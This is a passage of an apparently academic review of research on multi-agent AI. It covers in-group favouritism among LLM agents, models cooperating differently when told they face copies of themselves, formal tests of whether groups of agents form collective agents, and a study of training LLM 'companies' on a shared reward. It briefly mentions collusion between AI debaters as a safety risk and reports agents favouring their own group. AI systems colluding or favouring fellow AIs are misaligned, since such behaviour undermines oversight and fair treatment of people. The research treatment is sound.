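### What changes when giving has a cost

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tried to separate the effect of a group label from the effect of shared experience. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies using fifteen OpenAI models, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models from Anthropic. A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log records what each agent gave and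 received, and who belongs to which group.

Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group, with no memory of its previous decisions in the series. The conditions come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent can see the log. Favouritism is the number of points given to the in-group candidate minus the number given to the other. Chen calculates two effects from it:

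label effect = favouritism with a label and no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with a label and a history − favouritism with a label alone

The decision has two versions. In the costless version, the agent must give all ten points to others. In the costly version, it may keep as many as it likes. This difference matters a lot in the results for gpt-4.1-mini, one of the smaller OpenAI models.

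| | Label effect | History effect |
|---|---|---|
| Costless version | 6.23 | 0.42 |
| Costly version | 1.84 | 3.77 |

The label effect fell in the same way in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been above 3 points. In the costly version, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. In most models it grew as agents played more rounds before the test. It also extended to strangers who had the group's label but had never interacted with anyone; with gpt-4.1-mini, history added 3.49 points of favouritism towards them.

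When agents cannot keep points for themselves, history has little effect because many models already give nearly all the points to their own group based on the label alone. The wording of the task encourages this. Removing the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing cut the share of decisions in which one candidate got all ten points from over 50% to 25%. When agents could keep points, no candidate got all ten.

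Part of the change in both effects, though, arises because models gave away more points when they had a history. An agent that keeps six of its ten points can favour its group by at most four. Models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average without a history, and nearly all of them kept less than 3 with one. Without a history, gpt-4.1-mini kept about four points and gave away six, with a gap of 1.84 between the candidates. If it had given away all ten in the same proportions, the gap would have been about 3.1. With a history, the gap was about 5.6, so giving away more points explains at most about a third of the increase for this model.

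Many earlier minimal-group studies of language models used tasks in which a model gives up nothing by favouring its group. In the allocation task that *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes, for example, participants divide resources between two other recipients. Chen claims that every earlier study used such a task, but Leng and Yuan's models had their own points at stake, and two of them still responded clearly to the group label. That fits Chen's results reasonably well, since the label effect is smaller when favouring the group requires a sacrifice, but seldom zero.

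### Histories that reverse the favouritism

If agents favour their group because they are attached to it, they should continue to do so when other members don't. To test this, Chen replaced the ten rounds of play with four scripted histories. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone divided the points equally. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, both groups favoured themselves, but the in-group candidate had been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate had been generous.

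The table shows how much five of the models then favoured their own group in the costly version with labels hidden. A negative number means the agent gave more to the other group's candidate.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
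| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models favoured the other group when their own group had done so. When the group's record conflicted with the individual's, the four smallest OpenAI models sided with the stingy insider and the other eleven sided with the generous outsider.

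Agents in these tests could recognise the candidates by name even without labels. When Chen renamed the candidates and kept the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. So favouritism persists without labels only because agents remember individuals and how they behaved, and a label lets them treat strangers in the same way.

Three of the models in the table, gpt-6-astra and the two more capable Claude models, had seemed to have no group bias. When they played the ten rounds themselves, they split the points equally almost every time (gpt-6-astra did so in 590 of 592 replies), so they saw a history of equal splits. When gpt-6-astra saw a scripted history in which other agents favoured their own groups, it did the same, but it hardly responded to a record of only its own favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders but showed little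 favouritism towards its own group, whatever the others had done. The simplest version of Chen's account doesn't predict these limits to its conformity.

### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested what agents do when their own group turns on them. After ten ordinary rounds, two named members targeted the agent for five scripted rounds while the rest of the group went along. Agents answered a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with each group. In every OpenAI model, the answers changed from favouring the agent's own group to favouring the other. In 12 of the 15, agents also gave much less to members of their own group other than the two attackers, and mostly kept the points for themselves instead of giving them to the other group.

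Chen then compared an apology from the attackers, the return of the points they had taken, and a public reprimand of the attackers by the rest of the group. All three increased later favouritism towards the group, and the reprimand increased it most in 14 of the 15 models. With gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism fifteen rounds later was 2.3 points when nothing was done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the attackers almost nothing.

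One would expect this of agents that follow their group's norms, because a reprimand shows that the group disapproves of the attack. But Chen also predicted that agents would treat the rest of the group better after one member won a prize and shared it with the group. They did not, although they could all see it share the prize. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm only from repeated behaviour, which is plausible but was proposed after the result.

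### Is conformity an alternative to identity?

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, use labels to extend it to strangers, and stop relying on it when they know enough about an individual. The scripted histories are strong evidence against a fixed preference for one's own group, because that preference should have persisted after a history of equal splits. They also make it unlikely that the models are repeating what their training data contains about minimal groups, since that would not lead them to favour outsiders.

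Identity in a broader sense is harder to rule out. Abrams and colleagues found that people conform more to their own group than to others, so conformity can be a sign of identification. To test whether agents also give special weight to their own group's behaviour, Chen could have the agent's group split points equally while the other group favours itself, but none of the six scripts does this. Soffer and colleagues did find that models follow their own group more readily than an opposing one, but the task was about correct answers and the effect was much smaller than in people.

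Agents might also be repaying others for how they were treated. When an agent's own group favours the other group, its fellow members have been giving it less than they gave outsiders, so an agent that simply repaid generosity would also give them less, without conforming to any norm. Agents that declined a free move to a richer group often explained that their fellow members had repaid their support. The reprimand is better evidence for conformity, since it worked better than getting the points back. The experiments show that favouritism depends on the observed record, but they do not clearly separate conformity from reciprocity.

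The size of the history effect also depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 in gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in gpt-4o. The example in the first table therefore depends on one style of prompt. In nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings tested, and Chen limits the main claim about history to those models. The reversal under scripted histories is more robust, as it occurred in every OpenAI model under both wordings tested.

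Agents' stated loyalties often didn't match their behaviour. In one test, the other group attacked the agent's group while a neutral third group was available. No agents using gpt-4.1 or gpt-6-astra said they would leave, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points. In another test, Chen moved agents to a new group. Most of those using gpt-5.6-terra still said they belonged to the old one, but when they chose between two strangers, they favoured the one with the new group's label by 9.8 points. In both cases, a questionnaire alone would have suggested a lasting identity.

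However, agents sometimes gave up points in ways that look more like identification with the group. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents gave up a point to publicly disavow a group member caught cheating. After a member won a tournament, 79% of gpt-6-astra agents gave up a point to display the group's badge, while none did in the control condition. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, agents would do this to gain or protect identity utility. Conformity doesn't explain these choices as easily, because the agents had not seen others do the same. The models may have been imitating how people behave in stories about pride and shame. The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents gave up a point to disavow a cheater in 12% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents never did.

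### Playing against a copy of oneself

If a shared colour has some effect, being the same model might have more. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing a public goods game against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so a player got

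(10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it loses 0.2 points each time, whatever the other player does. But if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

In the first two experiments, models told they were playing themselves were actually playing a different model. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The prompts also told models to prioritise the common good or their own points, or gave no such instruction. The second experiment reworded the prompts and stopped reminding models each round who their partner was or asking them to explain their choices. The table shows how a model's average contribution changed when it was told it was playing itself instead of "another AI agent".

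| Model | Both told to serve the common good: first experiment | Second experiment | Both told to serve themselves: first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models told to be selfish contributed more to a supposed copy of themselves, while models told to cooperate contributed less. Every model except Llama 4 showed gaps of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the partner's behaviour could have had any influence. In the second experiment, the changes were much smaller, and some went in the opposite direction. That experiment changed three things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The constant reminders may have made models suspicious, as in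 one game where Claude Sonnet 4 counted them and complained about the seventh.

Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together, using the second set of prompts. All the copies had the same instructions, and the conditions differed only in whether the prompt told them who they were playing with. When told to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed more if it was told it was playing with copies of itself, by up to about 2.5 points in a round. Among models told to act selfishly, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the twelve comparisons in this experiment were statistically significant.

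A shared identity should presumably push contributions in one direction, but in the first experiment selfish models contributed more and cooperative ones contributed less. A selfish player also has a reason to cooperate with a copy without feeling any loyalty to it. If it expects the copy to make the same choice, it is effectively choosing between 16 points each and 10 points each. That could explain the increase among selfish models, but not the decrease among cooperative ones. The models' explanations seldom mentioned that they were playing against themselves, but occasionally mentioned that both players were AI systems with similar reasoning abilities.

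### Reading about a group and learning in one

In all these games, the points are only numbers in a prompt. Chen's costly version changes the text the model responds to, but the model never receives a reward and its network doesn't change between rounds. The history of play is in the log, and when Chen withheld the log from an agent that had played all ten rounds, only the smaller label effect remained.

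A reinforcement learner stores its experience in its network. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that started with no knowledge of groups and learned from images and rewards. They became biased towards arbitrary colours as familiar ones became associated with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour could overcome the bias, but this took longer than acquiring it. Training a language model on its group's reward could likewise leave a preference that no longer depends on a log. Games that only prompt the model cannot test this.

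## How can one test whether a group is itself an agent?

Calling a group an agent is useful only if its supposed goal helps us predict what it does. Every behaviour fits some goal, so a useful test has to reject goals that don't help with prediction. For example, six Cleanup agents that move at random are maximising a utility that is always 0, since nothing they could do would raise it. They are also maximising a utility that is 1 for the exact moves they made and 0 for any others. The first utility fits any behaviour, and we could write down the second only after the agents had moved.

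In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, even if its members do not share beliefs or desires. A company may meet these conditions through its accounts, its strategy and its board meetings. The conditions are harder to apply to six neural networks, because it is unclear which of the numbers inside them would represent the river for the group as a whole.

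Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) are concerned that several simple AI systems might form a collective agent with goals that none of the systems has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, they judge whether a group is an agent only by its behaviour, so the group needs no model of itself and even an ant colony could qualify.

### Agents would act differently in a different world

The approach builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

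Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should learn to go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that turns right out of habit would look just as clever in the original set-up, but would not adapt to either change.

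Jørgensen and colleagues describe such situations with a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs in which arrows show what affects what. Each item has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces it. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the floor's is the chance of slipping. A decision-maker is an agent with a particular utility if its rule is a rational response to the other mechanisms, given that utility, whatever those mechanisms are. The usual standard of rationality is *best response*, meaning that no other rule would earn more utility on average if everything else stayed the same.

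They also require the decision-maker to behave differently in at least two sets of circumstances, to exclude trivial cases. This rules out the rock but not the constant utility. A mouse that changed direction erratically whenever the ice changed would meet this requirement and still be maximising a constant utility. A convincing test therefore also needs a utility for which most responses would be wrong.

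MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, deal with constant utilities more directly by giving each goal a score. They imagine a goal-seeker that prefers actions with higher expected utility but sometimes makes mistakes, and they choose the error rate that best fits the observed behaviour. The score is

average of [ log(probability the goal-seeker would choose this action) − log(probability of choosing it at random) ]

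A mouse that can tell which of two sides the cheese is on scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. If the utility is constant, the score is 0 whatever the mouse does, because a goal-seeker with nothing to gain would move at random. The score does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69.

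### When one agent can stand in for several

To extend this from individuals to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues use *causal abstraction*. One model describes all the members and another describes the group as a single agent. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two routes lead to the same answer:

1. Change something in the detailed model, let the members respond, and translate the outcome into group terms.
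2. Translate the change into group terms first, and let the single agent respond.

The routes must agree both when nothing has changed and after every change that has a translation. A model that only summarises past behaviour could easily fail this test.

The paper's first example is an *actor-critic* learner, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction error falls. Neither has the actual reward as its utility. If the critic wrongly predicted a large reward for doing nothing, the actor would do nothing. The critic gains as much from correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

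Suppose the actor can clean a river or wait. The river ends up clean with probability 0.7 if the actor cleans and 0.2 if the actor waits. The learner gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the river is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty, until the designer swaps these two reward probabilities.

| | Prediction for cleaning | Prediction for waiting | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean river usually rewarded | 0.66 | 0.26 | Clean |
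| Dirty river usually rewarded | 0.34 | 0.74 | Wait |

A single agent maximising the actual reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in a one-step problem with two actions and two states. This explains why the pair has an incentive to influence the river, although a standard analysis of each part's incentives suggests that neither does. Kenton and colleagues had already proposed describing the pair as a single agent, but gave no argument for doing so.

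The proof assumes that the critic predicts as accurately as possible. The simpler model also has no counterpart to the critic, so it cannot represent what happens if somebody tampers with the critic. The actor and critic together are therefore equivalent to a single reward-maximiser only for changes to the actor, the river or the reward.

#### Shared rewards do not guarantee a group agent

The paper's example of a failure is the game Hi-Lo, in which two players always receive the same payoff and do best if both play High. If each player only has to choose the best response to the other, they can settle on Low, which a single agent choosing for both would never do. The single-agent model is therefore wrong whenever the pair settles on Low.

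MacDermott and colleagues' score supports the same conclusion if we treat the pair's joint choice as one decision among four plans. A pair that always plays High scores 1.39, the maximum, while one that always plays Low scores 0.04.

Whether a shared reward produces a group agent depends on how the players reason. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider players who each assume the other will adapt to their choice. Both then play High, as team reasoners would, and the single-agent model is correct for any payoffs they might share, provided one plan is clearly best.

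### Groups that cannot be agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. The result has three conditions:

- The single-agent model is a *strong* abstraction, meaning that every change one can describe at the group level corresponds to some change among the members.
- The model keeps apart all the different situations on which the group's decision may depend.
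- The members responsible for the decision have fixed rules, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If no member changes its rule, the members together respond to any given situation exactly as before. The group-level description does not merge situations, so the group's rule cannot appear to change either.

Without the second condition, a group could seem to adapt even if its members' policies were fixed. Suppose six agents always clean when there is a lot of waste and pick apples when there is a little, but the group-level model records both cases as "some waste". If heavy waste becomes more common, the group will clean more often when the model records "some waste", although no agent's policy has changed.

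The third condition makes the result narrow, since it rules out any group in which even one of the members making the decision is responsive. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help with AI debate, where two systems argue against each other and safety depends on their not colluding. But debaters that adjust their strategies to each other would not meet the condition.

The condition does apply to a trained Cleanup team once its networks stop changing. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individual learners. By their definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects during training. They likewise count a thermostat as an agent only together with the people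 who designed it.

### Countries as agents

In practice, a group-level model will rarely be exact. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore used a simulation to measure how nearly countries behave like agents under different voting systems. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from pollution in their own country up to a point, but suffers from the world total:

utility = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

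Here q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers lowered citizens' a by various amounts, as a tax might, and calculated what the countries would then choose. Three voting systems set each country's pollution:

- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* voting chooses the level that maximises the citizens' total utility, and uses payments to give them a reason to report their preferences truthfully.
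- *Median voting* chooses the middle of the levels that citizens prefer.
- *Random dictator* voting lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

The group-level model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes to the citizens affect the countries' utilities, and the researchers tested it on 500 new examples. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the citizens' preferences changed. Each error is the sum over the five countries, averaged across examples.

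| Voting system | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first row is mainly a check on the method. Adding up citizens' utilities gives a utility of the same form, so a country using this system is exactly an agent, and the error comes from the estimation. Median voting isn't guaranteed to fit well, so its small error is more informative.

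However, the five-agent model could have fitted almost any deterministic voting system. In the model, each country chooses

q = α/2 − δ·Q

where δ is fixed for each country and the network sets α. Whatever the five pollution levels turn out to be, setting each country's α to 2(q + δ·Q) reproduces them exactly. The network also saw the changes to all 1,000 citizens when it set each α. The low errors therefore show that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn, which falls short of showing that countries pursue goals. It would be a stricter test to let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, and then check whether the country responds to changes abroad as its utility predicts. The researchers used cases of this kind to estimate δ, but the errors in the table do not test it separately.

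The failure under random dictators is also ambiguous. Once the dictator is drawn, each country acts exactly as its dictator would, so it is an agent for that one decision. The model fails because the goal changes from draw to draw, and no one could predict the draw from citizens' preferences alone. The simulation works well as a proof of concept, which is how Jørgensen and colleagues present it.

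### A test for a Cleanup team

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest multi-agent reinforcement learning as a testing ground, but they ran no experiments on it. A test of six agents in Cleanup could proceed in four steps:

1. Choose a goal for the group in advance, such as the total number of apples.
2. Work out what a single agent controlling all six would do in several versions of the game.
3. Train the six agents afresh in each version, several times, until their behaviour settles.
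4. Compare their behaviour with the prediction, and with the predictions of rival explanations.

Retraining matters because one cannot tell from a team with frozen networks whether it would have learned something else. It is also necessary to wait for behaviour to settle, because the framework describes stable outcomes and learning agents sometimes keep cycling through the same behaviours.

A simplified version of Cleanup shows what the predictions might look like. Suppose that the river needs K cleaners, and that each picker gets 100 apples if there are enough cleaners and proportionally fewer if there are not. With k agents cleaning, the total harvest is

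(6 − k) × 100 × min(1, k/K)

The table gives the number of cleaners that different explanations predict when the amount of waste changes.

| Version of the game | One agent maximising the total | Three pairs, each maximising its own harvest | Six selfish agents | A fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little waste (K = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Normal (K = 2) | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Much waste (K = 4) | 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

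Seeing two cleaners in the normal game would be weak evidence, because three of the four explanations allow it. Those explanations predict different numbers of cleaners in the version with much waste. A single agent would use three there, because moving a fourth member from picking to cleaning would cut the harvest from 225 to 200. Three separate pairs would stop at two cleaners, since each pair gains by leaving the extra work to the others. The test can therefore also indicate whether the agent, if there is one, is the whole group or a smaller team within it.

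For the real game, one would have to measure the payoffs instead of assuming them. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which treats each trained policy as a single move. One could train some cleaners and some pickers, run them together in every combination, and use the resulting harvests as the payoffs in place of the formula.

The designer could also make a change that should not affect a group that maximises its total harvest, such as crediting one agent's apples to another. The total stays the same, so the group should harvest as much as before, while a selfish agent that loses its apples has no reason to keep picking.

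The evidence would count against group-level agency if the team kept two cleaners in every version of the game, matched the predictions for pairs or individuals better than those for the whole group, or settled on a different arrangement each time it was trained. Radke and colleagues' team of six, which shared all its rewards, would fail the test in the normal game, before anyone changed the amount of waste, because it usually had four cleaners when two were enough.

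The framework also allows looser standards, such as coming within a certain percentage of the best result, which may suit real learners better because they are only roughly rational. But the standard has to be fixed beforehand because it can change the result. When there is a lot of waste, groups with two, three or four cleaners all achieve at least 88% of the best harvest. All three would pass with a 15% allowance, which would remove the most useful distinction in the table.

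A team that passed the test would be an agent only together with its training. Passing would not be surprising if the designer had rewarded every member for the total harvest, because the training aimed at that goal. It would be more interesting if agents that kept much of their own reward still responded as a single agent would.

### Information that only the group has

Another approach measures whether a group carries information that its members lack individually. Suppose two people each choose an odd or even number at random. We can't tell from either number alone whether the sum is odd or even, but we can from both together. Such information is called *synergy*. If each member alone provides the same information, it is *redundant*.

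Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents lower their numbers by 5 after learning that the total was too high, it falls by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better if they respond differently.

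One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with the sum of its parts:

S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k,now; V_next)

V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's proposal, and I is mutual information. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual proposals do when their separate contributions are added up.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the control condition, agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. After correction for bias, S was typically above zero in all three conditions. But when each group was tested separately, only about 3.5% were significant at the 5% level, fewer than one would expect by chance. The evidence comes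 from pooling many groups, so it is weak evidence about any particular one.

Synergy was clearest in the control groups, which were also poorly coordinated. A group that keeps overshooting in both directions has a predictable error but is not a capable agent. Riedl therefore also measured how much any three agents together revealed about the group's next error. This amount was about zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive when agents thought about each other. Even then, three agents revealed no more than the most informative pair among them, so Riedl attributes the coordination to agents aligning with the group's overall result.

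The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs a common aim as well as different contributions. However, the two measures are hard to separate from performance.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a general requirement for calling a system's behaviour emergent. They acknowledge that whether behaviour meets this requirement depends on what counts as a part, what is being predicted and over what period, and how redundancy is measured. They see their method as complementing causal abstraction.

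The two methods can disagree. If all the citizens of a country were identical, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would make the country an agent with the same goal as each of them, but its citizens would provide only redundant information. Similarly, if ten agents always made the same proposal, each proposal would predict the next error as well as the group's error does, and S would be −9 times the information that the group's error gives about the next one. Conversely, a group can have synergy without a goal. Riedl notes that simple processes such as contagion also produce it. The measure can show that members' behaviour fits together in a way worth investigating, but finding out whether the group pursues a goal still requires changing its circumstances.

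### Fitting a single mind to a group

Some researchers assume that the group is an agent and then estimate what kind of agent it would be. They use *active inference*, a theory in which an agent has a model of how its observations arise and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. The agent needs a boundary, called a *Markov blanket*, made up of the observations and actions that connect its inside with the outside. If a group has such a boundary, researchers can in principle treat it as an agent of the same kind as its members.

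Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, tried this on a simulated group choosing between three slot machines. One machine gave the usually preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the other two gave it 20% of the time. A sensory agent passed each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which were given the odds in advance and voted for a machine. An active agent then made the group's choice. The researchers fitted a single-agent model to the group's outcomes and choices, and estimated its *precision*, which measures how consistently it chooses the best option.

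| What the researchers varied | The group's precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all agents identical, choice drawn in proportion to votes | Same as each member's |
| Members' precision | Close to the members' average, but rising more slowly |
| Voting rule: the most popular machine always wins | Much higher than the members', especially in large groups |
| Members' preferences | Much lower |

If each of 100 agents votes for the best machine 60% of the time, a group that draws its choice in proportion to the votes also picks that machine 60% of the time. If the group instead takes the machine with the most votes, it picks the best one almost always. The voting rule can thus make a group a much more consistent agent than any of its members, even though the members themselves have not changed. When the members want different outcomes, their votes partly cancel out and the group looks indecisive.

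These results show how the features of a group-level agent can depend on its internal organisation, but they are weak evidence that the group is an agent. Waade and colleagues built the boundary by hand and did not compare the single-agent model with alternatives. They also point out that different agents can produce the same behaviour. For instance, an agent with no preferences would look like one with very low precision. The slot machines' odds never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the group's choices would adapt.

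Exact links between members and group may also be rare. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proves that a collection of specially designed agents, taken as a whole, performs a form of inference, but the link breaks after simple changes to the agents or to how they interact. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several agents share a boundary, including that they affect each other only through their own observations and actions.

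Unlike most of this research, *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) starts with a model of what a school of fish as a whole would infer about which way the water gets darker. It proposes that the school's movements carry out that inference. An experimenter could test such a model much as one would test the Cleanup team, by changing the pattern of light and dark and checking whether the school turns as a single agent with that model would.

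## Have trained groups behaved as agents in their own right?

These tests require groups that have learned to work together, and until recently most such groups played small games. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at General Reasoning trained language models to work as small companies on software, mathematics, finance and research, with a single reward for the whole company. It is probably the largest experiment so far in training agents on a collective reward. The researchers did not run a causal test like the one proposed for the Cleanup team, but much of what they measured is relevant to it.

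### One score for a whole company

Each of these companies has a chief executive and up to eight specialists. One network with 120 billion parameters plays all of them, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The training program draws a task and a limit on the number of specialists, from none to eight.
2. The chief executive reads the task, decides whom to hire and writes a role description for each specialist.
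3. The agents work at the same time on shared files. They can post on a message board, send each other private messages and read each other's full records.
4. The attempt ends when the task does, when the chief executive finishes, or when time runs out.
5. The program adds up all the reward that any of the agents earned and compares the total with 15 other attempts at the same task.
6. If the total is above average, the program makes everything that any agent in the company wrote more likely in future. If it is below average, the program makes all of it less likely.

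The size of the adjustment depends on the company's *advantage*, which in most environments is

advantage = (company's total − average of the 16 totals) / (standard deviation of the 16 totals)

Suppose eight of the 16 companies earn 60 and the other eight earn 40. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the advantage is +1 for the companies that earned 60 and −1 for the others. Training reinforces everything an idle specialist wrote in a company that earned 60, and discourages the work of an excellent specialist in one that earned 40.

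This is the credit assignment problem again. By the earlier calculation, detecting one member's contribution equally well takes eight times as many episodes in a team of nine as in a team of two. Zarov and colleagues used many attempts per update, 3,200 at first and up to 14,400 later, instead of estimating each member's contribution.

A company also lost reward for every specialist it could have hired but did not, so its size is weak evidence of the size it would have chosen without that penalty. Companies had a reason to work in parallel because they earned nothing after a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training.

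The reward contains no identity term. Agents receive no reward for acting as a good specialist should, and the whole company shares one total, so there are no outsiders to exclude.

### Better scores, mostly from more thinking

On 16 benchmarks not used in training, the companies' average score rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The finished model also scored higher as a company of up to eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Across all 16, the company scored 3.6 points higher on average.

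A company also writes far more text than a single agent does, so Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the company. In the other, eight agents worked without communicating, and a ninth copy of the model chose the best answer. The table shows results on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Company of up to eight specialists | Single agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
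|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding obscure facts) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

A single agent gets almost all of the company's gain in mathematics by thinking for longer. Across the 11 benchmarks where the company beat the ordinary single agent, the longer-thinking agent recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the company on average. JobBench is the best case for the company in this table, presumably because the work divides into parts that somebody then has to combine.

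The companies clearly saved time. The researchers estimate, leaving out delays on busy computers, that the companies reached similar scores in about a third of the time the longer-thinking agent took and just over half the time the separate agents took. The time saved matters to anyone paying for the work, but it is weak evidence of group-level agency, because a factory also finishes sooner with eight machines than with one.

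Training apparently taught the model something about working in a company. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower as a company than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, using the same tools. Zarov and colleagues caution that those models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

The companies also changed how they organised themselves. In environments where they had to build software from scratch, specialists in early companies all reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive more often hired a lead engineer, and lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The lead usually wrote the central piece of the program, and the others tested it, reviewed it or built on it. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead spent 6.5% of its actions on coordination,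 compared with 31% for the other specialists.

This arrangement reduces communication. Nine agents who all talk to each other have 36 connections, while nine agents have only eight if everyone except the one at the top reports to one other agent. Coordination took 12% of working time in companies limited to one specialist and 30% in those limited to eight. The increase looked much more like what would be expected from a hierarchy than from a group in which everyone talks to everyone.

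The share of attempts containing at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. This figure is less informative than it seems, because attempts also got longer, from 1.3 hours on average to 2.5. If a 1.3-hour attempt has a 40% chance of containing a review, and agents keep reviewing at the same rate, a 2.5-hour attempt has a chance of

1 − 0.6^(2.5/1.3) = 63%

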